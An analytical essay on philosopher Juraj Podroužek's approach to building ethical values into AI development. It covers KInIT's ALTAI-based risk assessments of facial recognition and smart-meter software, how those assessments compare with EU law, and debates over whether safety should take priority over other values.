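# Juraj Podroužek's approach to building ethical values into AI systems

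## Why Podroužek wants ethics worked on during development

Juraj Podroužek is a philosopher who works on the ethics of artificial intelligence and leads the Ethics and Human Values in Technology team at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies (KInIT), a non-profit research institute in Bratislava. He argues that the people who build an AI system should work through its ethical problems with an ethicist's help while they are building it. According to KInIT's *Juraj Podroužek*, he earned a doctorate in philosophy, did research in semantics and analytic philosophy, and spent over a decade in the technology industry as an analyst and manager before returning to research. He co-founded E-tika, a group that studies the social effects of digital technology, and from 2020 to 2025 he sat on CERAI, a committee that advises a Slovak government ministry on the ethics and regulation of AI.

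Podroužek's years in industry inform his view. In Innovatrics' *Data ethicist Juraj Podroužek*, an interview from when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, he recalls that he kept meeting moral dilemmas at work that intuition alone did not settle. Innovatrics has an interest in some of what follows, since it develops facial recognition and KInIT, in *It's correct to set red lines for AI*, names it as a partner and one of the institute's founders.

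### Ethics by design and its neighbours

A position like his is usually called ethics by design. Dainow and Brey (2021), in *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence*, describe it as bringing ethical principles into the development process, so that a team deals with ethical issues as early as possible and keeps following them up. They wrote the note at the European Commission's request, mainly for researchers on EU-funded projects, and it is not official EU guidance. Ethics by design treats a principle such as transparency as a requirement of the system, like any other. Part of the reason for doing this early is technical. Software that approves personal loans, for example, has to be able to explain each decision, and some deep learning techniques make that difficult. A team therefore makes an ethical choice when it picks its technique, long before there is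 a product to review.

"Ethics by design" is a fair description of Podroužek's position, but he does not use the phrase in either of the two long interviews in which he sets out his view. He talks about "ethical design" and about bringing ethics into the design of AI.

Much of this draws on an older method, value-sensitive design (VSD), which Batya Friedman began in the 1990s. Value Sensitive Design's *About VSD* gives its aim as accounting for human values systematically throughout the design process. Designers move back and forth between conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. For a face-recognition gate at an office building, they would use the conceptual investigation to work out whom the gate affects and what privacy or consent would mean for those people. In the empirical investigation, they would ask or observe employees and visitors to learn what they know about the gate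 and what they mind. In the technical investigation, they would examine how the gate's features help or hinder these values, for instance how long it stores the face of someone it refused. VSD also distinguishes direct stakeholders, who design, use or manage a system, from indirect stakeholders, whom the system affects although they do none of these. The guard at the gate is a direct stakeholder, while a passer-by whose face the camera catches is an indirect one.

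The list of values that Podroužek works from comes from Brussels. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, in *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, calls AI trustworthy when it is lawful, ethical and robust. The European Commission set the group up in 2018, and it spells the idea out in seven requirements:

1. Human agency and oversight: people keep their basic rights and can supervise what the system does.
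2. Technical robustness and safety: it works accurately, withstands attacks and has a plan for when it fails.
3. Privacy and data governance: the organisation protects personal data and controls who can use it.
4. Transparency: people can trace how the system reached a result and get an explanation of it.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: it does not treat groups unfairly, and people with different abilities can use it.
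6. Societal and environmental well-being: its makers consider what it does to society, democracy and nature.
7. Accountability: someone can audit the system, and people whom it harms can seek redress.

The Assessment List (ALTAI) is a self-assessment questionnaire that the group finished in 2020. It has more than a hundred questions on the seven requirements, and an organisation that answers them receives recommendations for each requirement. Podroužek's team uses it as the core of its own assessments. *Utilising the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (Gavornik, Podroužek and colleagues, 2022) gives a slightly different seven, omitting privacy and data governance and splitting the fifth requirement in two. This is a slip, since the same paper later counts privacy among the seven.

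### The argument

Podroužek's case is spread over interviews and co-written papers. Put in order, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Technologies carry the values of the people who make them.
2. Abstract ethical principles do not tell a development team what to do.
3. Complying with the law does not replace a company's own moral deliberation.
4. Therefore, ethicists should work inside development teams instead of criticising them from outside.

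On the first premise, he rejects the comparison with a knife, which does good or harm depending only on who holds it. Developers already follow standards to build security and accessibility into their products, and he thinks they can do the same for dignity, autonomy or privacy. But as he words it, the premise is stronger than the argument needs. As Solarova, Podroužek and colleagues (2022) note in *Reconsidering the regulation of facial recognition in public spaces*, facial recognition has often failed on dark-skinned people, mostly because developers trained it on data that suited lighter-skinned ones. Presumably few of the engineers valued that outcome. The argument needs only the weaker claim, which is much harder to deny, that design decisions make some outcomes more likely, whoever uses the product and whatever its designers intended.

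The second premise rests on the KInIT team's experience with ALTAI. One of the questionnaire's recommendations is to "establish mechanisms to ensure fairness in your AI system". Gavornik and colleagues argue that such advice will not help a team devise concrete changes. The evidence in their position paper is their own work with companies and research groups, but the example is fairly convincing on its own. A team whose face recogniser does badly on some groups could collect more photographs, change the threshold at which the software declares a match, or put a guard at the gate to check refusals. The recommendation does not help the team choose among these options. Podroužek adds that a company can click through the list and consider the matter done, and that some of the questions make little sense to a company without an expert to explain them.

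The third premise, that ethics could fill a "policy vacuum" left by the lack of AI regulation, is weaker now than when Podroužek spoke to Innovatrics. The EU has since passed the AI Act, which makes the vacuum much smaller. According to Zulehner (2024), most facial recognition now counts as high-risk under the Act, so it must meet technical requirements and be assessed for its effect on fundamental rights before first use. The premise can still hold, because someone in the company has to think through the assessment the law requires, and Dainow and Brey likewise argue that meeting legal obligations is not enough for ethical compliance. Podroužek's other reason is commercial. He says that employees with a moral compass may leave a company that ignores it, and clients may abandon one whose values exist only on paper, while a seal of trustworthiness could attract buyers as a fair-trade sticker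 does. He offers no figures. This argument gives companies a reason to care about ethics, but it doesn't show that the law leaves ethical questions open.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion does not quite follow, because they show only that someone has to do ethical work during development, and engineers could do it by themselves. Dainow and Brey partly support this option. They translate principles into tasks for each phase of a project, attach a sample checklist, and recommend bringing in an ethicist if one is available. Podroužek wants more conversation. In KInIT's *Meet Juraj Podroužek* he says that his team did not want to be "philosophers sitting in the corner criticising everyone else", and that it set out, at least initially, to avoid checklists. He thinks preaching about Clearview, whose facial recognition he gives as an example of infringing privacy, achieves little.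 He prefers workshops in which developers build the arguments themselves, and he hopes they will keep noticing such problems after the ethicists have left, an ability he calls moral sensitivity.

The argument therefore also assumes, without stating it, a fourth premise that developers learn to handle ethical problems better by discussing them with an ethicist than by working through a checklist. This is an empirical claim, and the case for putting ethicists inside the team depends on it more than on the other three premises.

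### Uses that better design cannot rescue

Podroužek thinks some systems cannot be made acceptable through good design. He told Innovatrics that there should be "red lines" around areas such as mass surveillance and manipulation techniques, because these inherently conflict with trustworthy AI. Mass surveillance of the public, for example, is incompatible with people's right to privacy. But he thinks very few practices are inherently unethical, even in biometrics, and for the rest he prefers that developers assess and address the risks before the product reaches the market.

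In their paper on facial recognition, Solarova and colleagues propose a test for telling the two apart. A ban is reasonable, in their view, when a technology by its nature creates untenable risks that no countermeasure can balance. They apply the test by judging how well a given countermeasure could work in four places where a camera might identify people: airports, entrances to office buildings, stadiums and open streets. They call the first three semi-open public spaces, where access is to some degree regulated and people may expect to show who they are. Streets and squares are open public spaces, which anyone may enter.

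| Risk | Countermeasure | Airports, offices, stadiums | Open streets |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do not know about the system or its purpose | Inform them before they enter | Good | Poor |
| People have no way to refuse recognition | Separate entrances for conventional access | Good | Poor |
| The operator stores data and uses it for other purposes | Shorter storage and detailed logs | Good | Good |
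| The system undermines autonomy and the right to be heard | Keep traditional identification as an alternative | Good | Poor |

The street case fails because a street has no entrance where a notice could be posted, and nobody knows in advance who will walk down it. Giving people a route around the cameras would also defeat the cameras' purpose. The benefits look small too. In Cologne, such cameras analysed thousands of people a day, but less than 0.1% of the recorded material had any value as evidence. The "good" ratings also come with conditions. A passenger who declines a face scan at an airport may worry about looking suspicious, so the authors want the alternative to be treated as equal to the scan.

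These ratings are the authors' judgements about examples, none of which they tested. They do not call for a ban on street use, and conclude only that the law should treat open and semi-open spaces differently. The paper opposes a general ban on facial recognition, and Innovatrics, a facial recognition company, helped to found the institute that produced it. The authors declare Innovatrics as a partner, and their verdict on streets does little to help the industry, but readers have reason to examine the three columns of "good" ratings more closely than the one column of "poor" ratings.

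CERAI (2022) drew a similar distinction in a position dated 29 March 2022, two days before the journal received the paper. It asked lawmakers to consider separating public from semi-public spaces, and to class biometric identification in semi-public ones as high-risk. The committee wanted other parts of the draft AI Act to be stricter. It proposed dropping the distinction between live identification and identification from recordings, and it supported a ban on social scoring by anyone, not only by public authorities as in the original draft. Podroužek was one of several members, so the position does not prove what he thought on each point. The final Act restricts live identification by police but, as Zulehner observes, does not ban facial recognition outright in publicly accessible spaces.

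Testing for a red line takes the same work as ordinary design, because a team discovers that a countermeasure is hopeless by trying to specify it for a particular place. Dainow and Brey put this check at the start, when a team sets its objectives, and say that a project whose aim is incompatible with ethical values should not go ahead. They also want whoever is responsible for ethics to have the authority to enforce decisions. Podroužek does not explain in either interview what an ethicist inside the team should do on finding that the project crosses a red line. This seems a real gap, since he prefers cooperation to criticism.

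### The cost of starting early

A developer might accept all of this and still object to the timing. Nobody can foresee every use of a product at the start of a project, so the ethicists are partly guessing, and that guessing takes up working hours.

Ethical assessment does take time. KInIT's *Xolution* describes an assessment of X-bot, a system that automates business processes, which took six meetings between January and May and involved seven people from the company and three specialists from the institute. Dainow and Brey say a team should budget for such work from the outset and scale it to the project and the severity of the risks. They add that developers can meet many ethical requirements only by building the system in a particular way, which makes starting late expensive too. That is plausible, though neither they nor the KInIT team compare the cost of an early assessment with the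 cost of later repairs.

The objection is partly right about the guessing. Gavornik and colleagues point out that people may have accepted the use of data crawled from the public internet a few years ago and may not accept it now. An early workshop could easily have missed that change. But nobody has to treat the first assessment as final. Dainow and Brey ask teams to update it regularly as they learn more, and Podroužek describes the result of his team's work as a register of ethical risks that developers go on using, much like the registers companies keep for security. Some of the assessment also requires little guessing. Whoever orders a camera usually knows whether it will hang over an airport gate or a street, and by the reasoning above, that fact settles much of the assessment.

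The reply is weaker where a company sells a component for others to install. In Gavornik and colleagues' example of a facial recognition system, the risk that people will have to submit to identification without exception scores five out of five for likelihood. The developer foresaw this harm but did not control the entrances where the system would be used. The assessment lists its only available action as "influence", through guidelines that urge integrators to provide separate entrances.

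## How to run the assessment with a development team

The score for forced identification comes from an assessment procedure that Gavornik and colleagues presented at a workshop in Vienna in 2022. The KInIT team added steps to the ALTAI questionnaire where companies got stuck. The team knew of no established way to put the whole questionnaire into practice. Other researchers had mostly suggested clearer wording for the questions or tested them in a single field, such as driver assistance or healthcare. By the time of the workshop, the team had used its own version to assess facial recognition, tools that analyse sentiment on social media, and research projects that audited the recommendation algorithms of online platforms.

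### Expectations, stakeholders and data

The facilitators first agree with the company on what the assessment is for. ALTAI has no step for this, and in 2022 the team had not yet worked out how to add one. Podroužek told KInIT that his team now puts a lot of energy into the first meetings. The facilitators explain how the assessment will run and that it will produce a list of risks, not a code of conduct. Both sides also need a common language, so the ethicists learn the basics of the system and explain how ethics relates to the developers' work.

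Podroužek says that developers are joined by staff responsible for sales or for contact with users, and sometimes by the company's leadership. One practical reason to invite them is that many countermeasures are not changes to the code. A sales manager, unlike a programmer, can promise that the company will train its customers or change what it tells them.

The early workshops included a lot of theory about concepts such as fairness, justice and human dignity. Some teams could explore it in depth, but others could not absorb it. With those teams, the facilitators now work through real situations, using interactive boards and brainstorming. This change probably has a drawback, because whoever picks the situations also influences what the team notices.

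Next, the team lists everyone the system affects. ALTAI's questions mention end-users, "subjects" and society, which Gavornik and colleagues find too coarse. They start instead from the division into direct and indirect stakeholders, citing Friedman, Hendry and Borning's *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (2017). The team then places each group on a matrix of impact and sensitivity. Impact is how much foreseeable benefit or harm the system brings to the group, and sensitivity is how far the group is aware of those effects or sensitive to them. The company plans a separate way of communicating with the groups in each of the matrix's four segments.

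The security manager of an office building with a face-recognition gate knows all about the system. A courier who delivers there once a week may know nothing about it, yet loses time and perhaps pay whenever the gate fails to open. A team can easily forget people who are strongly affected but poorly informed, because they are unlikely to complain. The matrix makes them harder to overlook. Managers can also use it to see whom a later countermeasure will affect. But the impact axis combines benefits with harms, so an owner who saves money on guards and a courier who gets stuck outside could be placed equally high on it. A team that uses the matrix should record whether it means benefit or harm.

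Next, the team maps the data. ALTAI's privacy questions are general. For example, a company can say it considered the privacy implications of its data over the system's life cycle without having learned anything. Gavornik and colleagues often saw such questions fail to reveal specific problems, so they draw how data moves through the system and which stakeholders each movement affects, using a tool such as the Open Data Institute's Data Ecosystem Map. On the drawing they can note whether each source is reliable and appropriate, and whether the company uses it fairly. For the gate, the team would trace a single image and have to say whether the contractor who services the gate can open the stored pictures.

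### From questions to countermeasures

The team then works through ALTAI's questions, which the facilitators use as discussion prompts. A question about human oversight, for instance, could lead participants to ask whether a guard would ever overrule a wrong match. ALTAI's own recommendations come in no particular order. In the KInIT version, participants state the risks in their own system and score each from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for severity of impact. They also record which stakeholders each risk affects most and what type of action the company can take.

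Gavornik and colleagues published three rows of such a risk matrix for a facial recognition system:

| Risk | Most affected | Likelihood | Impact | Action | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced recognition: people must submit to identification without exception | People whom the system captures, informed or not | 5 | 4 | Influence | Best-practice guidelines for integrators, with separate entrances for conventional access |
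| Lack of awareness: people do not know what the recognition is for | People whom the system captures, informed or not; society | 4 | 4 | Act | Inform people before they enter and explain what to expect before they opt in |
| Over-reliance: people trust the machine's decisions and stop using their own judgement | Operators; third-party integrators | 4 | 3 | Influence | Onboarding courses on edge cases; guidelines on accuracy in specific uses |

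The authors do not combine the two scores. Multiplying them, as companies often do with security risks, gives 20 for forced recognition, 16 for lack of awareness and 12 for over-reliance. On those numbers alone, the company should deal with forced recognition first. But according to the action column, the company can only influence that risk, whereas it can act on lack of awareness itself. It could start on the notices straight away, but to reduce forced recognition it would have to get somebody else to change their plans. Guidelines are a weak way of doing that. A developer could also make a separate entrance a condition of the sales contract, or refuse to supply a site without one, though neither option appears in the published rows.

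Gavornik and colleagues do not define the action categories, and the difference between them is not obvious. The owner of a building normally decides both what notice hangs at the door and how many doors there are, yet the notice falls under "Act" and the doors under "Influence". Perhaps the developer intended to write the notice. A team that adopts the matrix should name the person who will carry out each countermeasure, because a countermeasure listed under "Act" may otherwise depend on a customer.

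The scores need similar care, because the paper does not explain how participants chose a 4 over a 3, and one impact score can cover several groups. Lack of awareness gets a single 4 for informed people, uninformed people and society as a whole, although someone who does not know about the camera presumably loses more than someone who does. Scoring each group separately would fix this but lengthen the table, which may already be long. Podroužek told Innovatrics that his team found over 30 moral and societal problems in one facial recognition system, which he did not name.

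### What the procedure takes from value-sensitive design

The KInIT team mainly takes the stakeholder analysis from VSD, and a recent study helps show what this leaves out. In *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Christina Cociancig and Hendrik Heuer review the literature on how researchers apply VSD to AI. *Designing Value-Sensitive AI* (2026), a summary by CAIS, the German research institute where Heuer leads a programme, reports that many studies refer to VSD without carrying out its conceptual, empirical and technical investigations in an integrated way. Cociancig and Heuer offer a framework with recommendations for closing such gaps.

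The KInIT procedure covers part of the VSD process. The KInIT team identifies the stakeholders, as in a conceptual investigation, but takes its values from ALTAI instead of asking which values matter to those people. The countermeasures partly serve as a technical investigation, at least when they change the product. The procedure has no separate step for the empirical investigation.

Gavornik and colleagues do not claim to carry out VSD in full, and a fixed list of values has the advantage that a company cannot drop fairness just because no interviewee mentioned it. The missing empirical work is harder to defend, because without it the matrix records what the company believes about the courier. A few conversations at the gate would be an easy way to check those beliefs.

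Cociancig and Heuer also found that AI systems vary so widely, from a single model to an arrangement of people and machines, that it is hard to identify the relevant stakeholders and values. In the facial recognition example, the KInIT team would have had no reason to discuss entrances if it had assessed only the software that compares faces. It evidently assessed more than that, but the procedure has no explicit step for deciding what to include. The first meeting, where the two sides agree on expectations, seems the natural place to decide this.

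### How the assessment goes wrong

Gavornik and colleagues warn against what the philosopher Luciano Floridi calls ethics shopping and ethics bluewashing. Ethics shopping means choosing the principles that require the least change, and ethics bluewashing means pretending to be ethical through superficial measures or unsupported claims. They think ALTAI's vagueness contributes to both. Part of their answer is to tie each principle to a specific risk and countermeasure.

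They expect this to help only partly, and the published rows support that view. A company that doesn't want to press its customers about separate entrances can keep every principle on the list and give forced recognition a 2 for likelihood. Superficial measures are also possible, since guidelines for integrators are easy to write and a developer could mark its highest-scoring risk as dealt with even if no integrator reads them. Counting the sites with a separate entrance would reveal this, but none of the three rows includes such a check.

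The people most affected may also be absent from the assessment. All the participants Podroužek mentions come from the partner company or from KInIT. In two of the three rows, the most affected are the people the camera captures. Staff who deal with users can pass on complaints, but only from people who knew enough to complain. Gavornik and colleagues acknowledge that involving the most affected stakeholders directly is still a challenge, and they have no method for it yet.

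Their other answer is to bring in third-party facilitators, who can clarify ambiguous questions and the trade-offs between requirements. A good facilitator could also object to a suspiciously low score or ask what the courier would say. But the facilitator must be free to annoy the client, and KInIT's own position shows why this is difficult.

KInIT's *Innovatrics* describes a series of ALTAI-guided workshops on SmartFace, a facial recognition product made by Innovatrics, which co-founded the institute. Podroužek and Gavornik were on the project team. The two organisations have smaller ties too. Ján Záborský of Innovatrics interviewed Podroužek for the company's magazine and was a guest on KInIT's *E-tika podcast*, which Podroužek co-hosts. These ties show that a facilitator from outside a company is not necessarily independent of it. The 2022 paper does not name the system in its example,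 so the three rows are not evidence about SmartFace.

How much this matters depends on the facilitator's task. Familiarity does little harm when the facilitator is explaining a concept or getting engineers to talk to sales staff, and it may even make people more candid. It matters more when the facilitator has to decide whether a countermeasure is good enough, because it gives them a reason to go easy on a founder. There is no sign that KInIT did so, but its account of the SmartFace workshops gives no scores or countermeasures, so an outsider cannot check. Gavornik and colleagues ask for third parties but set no conditions on their ties to the client. A reviewer with no connection to either side could judge the countermeasures from the finished register, without any change to the workshops.

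### How the steps compare with EU law

Gavornik and colleagues argue that their additions are compatible with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and with the AI Act. They worked from the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act, and the article numbers and dates have changed since. The table sets their steps beside the current law, so a company can see whether they repeat existing requirements.

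| KInIT step | Impact assessment under the GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder matrix | Views of the people concerned, where appropriate | Groups likely to be affected (Article 27); under-18s and other vulnerable groups (Article 9) |
| Data-flow map | Description of the processing and its purposes | Data governance (Article 10) |
| Risk scores | Risks to people's rights and freedoms | Risks to health, safety or fundamental rights (Article 9) |
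| Countermeasures | Measures to address the risks | Design changes, controls, information and training (Article 9) |
| Updating the register | Review when the risk changes | Monitoring after sale (Article 72, which was Article 61 in the proposal) |

Under the GDPR, an organisation must assess the impact of its data processing in advance if the processing is likely to create a high risk to people's rights. The duty falls on whoever decides what the data is for, which for an office gate is normally the company that runs the building, not the developer. That company must also assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate. The KInIT team adds no step for this question, but it is useful because a badge reader might do the job. If the company consults the people concerned, it could use the same conversations to correct the stakeholder matrix.

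The AI Act's closest match to the risk matrix is the duty to run a risk management system. It applies to providers of high-risk systems, meaning those who develop them, or have them developed, and put them on the market. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, both of which the KInIT team scores. But the duty goes further than the matrix. According to the European Commission's *Article 9*, providers must reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible before relying on controls, information and training. They must also judge the remaining risk acceptable and test the system against metrics that they set beforehand.

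The facial recognition rows would not meet this standard. Both "Influence" countermeasures consist of guidelines and courses, which providers may not use as a substitute for feasible design changes. To reduce over-reliance, for example, a developer could first consider hiding the software's result until the guard has entered their own. The table also has no column for the risk that remains after a countermeasure, and the likelihood scores are the participants' judgements, not test results.

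Some organisations must assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The European Commission's *Article 27* limits this duty to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems. An ordinary firm with a face-recognition gate at its own office would usually be exempt. The developer's influence over such customers then matters more, because nobody else has to carry out this assessment.

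The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act so that organisations that do have the duty can refer to sections of their GDPR assessment or copy them in. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by a network of digital rights groups, warns that this could become a shortcut that narrows the assessment to data protection. The assessment could then miss risks such as over-reliance, where a guard trusts a false match and wrongs the visitor even if the company stores every image lawfully.

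None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The same regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In general, a system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The "policy vacuum" that Podroužek described in 2022 therefore still partly exists for facial recognition.

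Official technical standards are late as well. According to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), one standard for high-risk systems has been published, on quality management, and the rest are still in development. A developer who wants to prepare for Article 9 now has to choose a method without them. The KInIT risk matrix would be a reasonable start, with extra columns for design alternatives, test results and remaining risk.

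## What the method finds that a safety review can miss

A risk matrix ranks only the risks that its makers have thought of. The KInIT team expects that working through all seven requirements will reveal problems that a narrower review would miss. The team has tried this with home electricity metering, for example. In *Beyond privacy and security*, Gavorník, Podroužek and colleagues (2024) examined software that estimates which appliances a household is using. They argue that privacy and security get most of the discussion, although other issues matter just as much.

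### How software reads a household from its meter

An electricity meter normally records only the total power a home is drawing. Non-intrusive load monitoring uses software to estimate how much of that total each appliance is using. In a talk announcement, TU Wien Informatics traces the idea to a 1985 report by George W. Hart of MIT. The alternative, a small measuring device on every socket, uses extra energy and gets in people's way.

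The software looks for the pattern that each appliance leaves in the total load. If the load jumps by 2,000 watts and falls by the same amount three minutes later, somebody has probably boiled a kettle. A fridge adds a small load that comes and goes day and night, while a washing machine draws a lot of power to heat its water and much less afterwards. The software has to find a set of appliances whose loads add up to the reading, and often more than one set fits.

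The task becomes harder when the meter reports less often. If the kettle runs for three minutes in a 15-minute interval, the meter records an average of 400 watts, the same as for a 400-watt appliance running the whole time. KInIT's *ZSE* describes a project with the electricity supplier ZSE to develop a method that is accurate enough on such low-resolution data.

Suppliers have good reasons to want this. According to TU Wien Informatics, researchers expect feedback on individual appliances to save around 12% of a household's energy. *Towards trustworthy Energy Disaggregation* (2022), a review of the technique, notes that a supplier could also spot a device drawing a lot of power at a peak hour and message its owner to ask them to run it later.

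The same estimates also show when people get up, cook and leave the house. In *Surveillance via Utility Power Flows*, Hart warned that people could abuse his technique for surveillance, that it might eventually erode civil liberties, and that this left its developers in an ethical quandary. He identified the privacy problem without a workshop, so the KInIT study is more useful for what it adds.

### Nineteen themes from one supplier

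Gavorník and colleagues surveyed the literature on smart metering and load monitoring for ethical and societal issues, then combined the results with findings from qualitative workshops at an electricity supplier that was piloting the technique. The supplier was probably ZSE, since co-author Gabriela Grmanová worked on KInIT's project with that company. The researchers identified 19 themes, related them to the seven requirements for trustworthy AI, and compared them with the practitioners' own views.

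Besides privacy and security, the themes include algorithmic bias, uneven access to infrastructure, and loss of human control and autonomy. Some invented cases show how each could arise. If a supplier trains its software on households without medical equipment, the software may classify a patient's oxygen machine as a heater and advise the patient to turn it off. A tenant whose landlord never installed a smart meter gets no advice, while the neighbours cut their bills. A customer who receives a message about peak hours may not know whether they are free to ignore it, particularly if the supplier later links such requests to the tariff.

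Nobody has stolen data or broken into the system in any of these cases, and in the second and third the software may work perfectly. A company could easily miss them if it looked only at the technical robustness and safety part of the EU expert group's list. *Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2019) quotes a typical question from an early version of that part. The question is whether the company has assessed the forms of attack to which its system could be vulnerable, and a thorough answer would not help the tenant.

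But the study does not show how much of this breadth came from the workshops. The 19 themes also draw on the literature, and sorting issues under seven headings, only two of which concern privacy or security, tends to produce a broad collection. A count of themes also cannot establish that those outside privacy and security are "equally important". That is the authors' judgement, and a reader who thinks surveillance in the home is much worse than a missed discount could accept all 19 themes and still put privacy first.

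Practitioners do not always take a broad view unprompted. *Smart grids and ethics*, a case study of one of the largest grid operators in the Netherlands, also combined a literature review with evidence from inside a company. The literature covered affordability, equity, sustainability and health, among other issues, but the interviewees talked mainly about privacy and to some extent about cybersecurity. The two studies used different methods in different countries, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that experts in a company need some sort of prompt to get beyond familiar concerns, which is a reason to work through ALTAI's questions.

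Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, recommend that designers both start from a fixed list of values and ask stakeholders what they care about. A list may omit something that matters in a particular place, but stakeholders may fail to put an important value into words, and the designers may not have found all the stakeholders. The smart-meter study did roughly what they recommend, except that its workshops gave the views of practitioners and not of the households whose meters the supplier reads.

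The workshops involved only one supplier, so they can't show what others would say, and a company that agrees to discuss the ethics of its pilot is probably more open to such questions than most. Showing that the KInIT procedure finds more than an ordinary safety or privacy review would also require a comparison. Two teams could assess the same pilot, each with one of the methods, and see which problems only one team found. Gavorník and colleagues did not set out to make this comparison.

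### When a safety measure harms somebody

Researchers who had no part in the KInIT work reached a similar conclusion. In *Beyond Safety*, a position paper for a 2022 workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Fiannaca, Bennett and two colleagues call preventing harm critical but argue that attending to it alone can crowd out other values. All four worked at Google Research and drew on their experience with technology for disabled people. They go beyond listing more risks by looking at cases where a measure that protects one person leaves another worse off.

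Their main example is a speech device for someone who cannot speak or type easily. The user enters a few words or letters, and a language model completes the sentence. Developers usually fit such models with filters against offensive or harmful text. Fiannaca and colleagues observed that these filters stop people from swearing or from talking about "taboo" interests such as smoking. They could also hinder a frank conversation with a doctor or intimate words to a partner. An earlier interview study by Shaun Kane, one of Fiannaca's colleagues on the paper, found that people with the motor neurone disease ALS who used such devices cared greatly about sounding like themselves, and that communication barriers led some of them to withdraw from social life.

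A filter that makes sense on a public chatbot therefore silences people here. A safety reviewer would count the filter as a success because it blocks offensive text, and would have no reason to ask who was trying to speak.

The other examples concern different kinds of conflict:

- **A false accusation.** A father photographed his son's skin infection for the paediatrician, and an automated safety system reported him to the police for possessing child pornography. According to the headline of the news report that the authors cite, the system belonged to Google, their own employer.
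- **Describing strangers to blind people.** Blind Americans from minority backgrounds did not want software to guess people's gender from images, because it might get it wrong. Blind women in India wanted it to do so, since approaching an unknown man for help could be dangerous or break a taboo.
- **Cameras worn on the head.** Observers found such a camera more acceptable when they thought its wearer was blind. But if blind people have to disclose their disability to justify the camera, they lose some privacy of their own.

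The second example is a conflict between two safety concerns. The Indian women wanted the description for their own safety, while the Americans feared a different harm. The example shows that a developer cannot decide what is safe without knowing who will use the product and where. This is closer to Solarova and colleagues' point about airports and streets than to a case against safety.

A defender of safety reviews could reply that all these cases involve harm, and that a competent reviewer ought to catch the harm of silencing a disabled person. Fiannaca and colleagues partly anticipate this reply. They cite a draft code of ethics for NeurIPS that defines safety as protection from harm, including harm to emotional and psychological well-being, and object that so wide a definition makes it hard to discuss trade-offs honestly. They have a point, because if "safety" covers both the listener's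 interest in not hearing abuse and the speaker's interest in choosing their own words, telling the team to put safety first does not help it decide about the filter. Still, much of the disagreement is about vocabulary. A reviewer who used the wide definition and asked the speaker as well as the listener would probably find the same problem.

The authors suggest that the company that makes the model let application developers adjust the filter's strength. The operator of a public chatbot would keep it strong, while the maker of a speech device could let the user set it. The authors prefer a personal setting to special access for disabled users, because special access would require people to reveal a disability. They accept, though, that a rule based on age may suit children.

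They point to value dams and flows, a VSD method for choosing among such designs. Designers ask stakeholders about possible features. A dam is a feature that some people strongly oppose, even if they are few, and a flow is one that many people want. Designers try to avoid dams and include flows. The method would be a useful addition to the KInIT matrix, where a shared impact score may hide a small group's strong objection.

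The paper offers limited evidence. It reports observations from the authors' own work and from earlier studies, some of it unfinished at the time, and it does not measure how often filters blocked legitimate speech or test the proposed controls. But the speech device is a good counterexample, and one is enough to refute the idea that more filtering is always better.

### Do severe harms come first?

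Adjustable filters also have an obvious weakness because anybody can turn them down. Fiannaca and colleagues mention Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people used to make harmful and pornographic pictures after its developers released it widely without safety filters. They acknowledge that giving different users different levels of filtering raises difficult ethical questions.

The answer depends partly on who bears the risk. The authors appeal to the "dignity of risk", the idea that disabled people should be able to weigh risks and benefits for themselves instead of having a designer do it for them. In the speech example, the risk is mostly that the user will offend someone, as any speaker might. The argument does not apply to a system that could help its user injure thousands of strangers, because the strangers have not accepted the risk.

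People who give safety priority usually have harms of this second kind in mind. The International Center for Future Generations' *We have no Science of safe AI* warns that developing AI without robust safety research could have irreversible consequences. It focuses on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, and notes that people differ widely over what making AI "safe" means. Irreversibility matters because nobody can correct a catastrophe afterwards the way a supplier can apologise for a pushy message and change it next month. A team's time is also limited, so working on the nineteenth theme leaves fewer hours for the worst one.

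The KInIT team's 1-to-5 score for impact addresses this only in part. If a company multiplies impact by likelihood, a disaster with the highest impact and the lowest likelihood scores 5, while forced recognition scores 20, so the disaster drops to the bottom of the list. The impact scale also stops at 5, so a wrongful arrest and an accident that kills thousands of people could receive the same score. This would matter a great deal for a frontier model, but it hardly matters for a face-recognition gate, because the worst outcomes there are bad but limited.

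A better solution is to take some harms out of the ranking. Umbrello and van de Poel distinguish values that a design promotes from values that it respects. Promoted values become criteria that designers meet as far as they can, while respected values mostly become constraints that any acceptable design has to satisfy, whatever its other merits. A company could treat the prevention of severe harm as a constraint and then weigh the lesser problems against each other. Podroužek's red lines work in much the same way, so his view is not a simple balancing of seven items.

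Even so, safety does not always come first. Umbrello and van de Poel include autonomy, fairness and explicability among the values to be respected, alongside the prevention of harm, and Podroužek draws one of his red lines at mass surveillance, which can destroy privacy without physically injuring anyone. On this approach, a harm's priority depends on its severity, not on whether it counts as a safety issue. That seems right, but it leaves open what to do when two constraints conflict.

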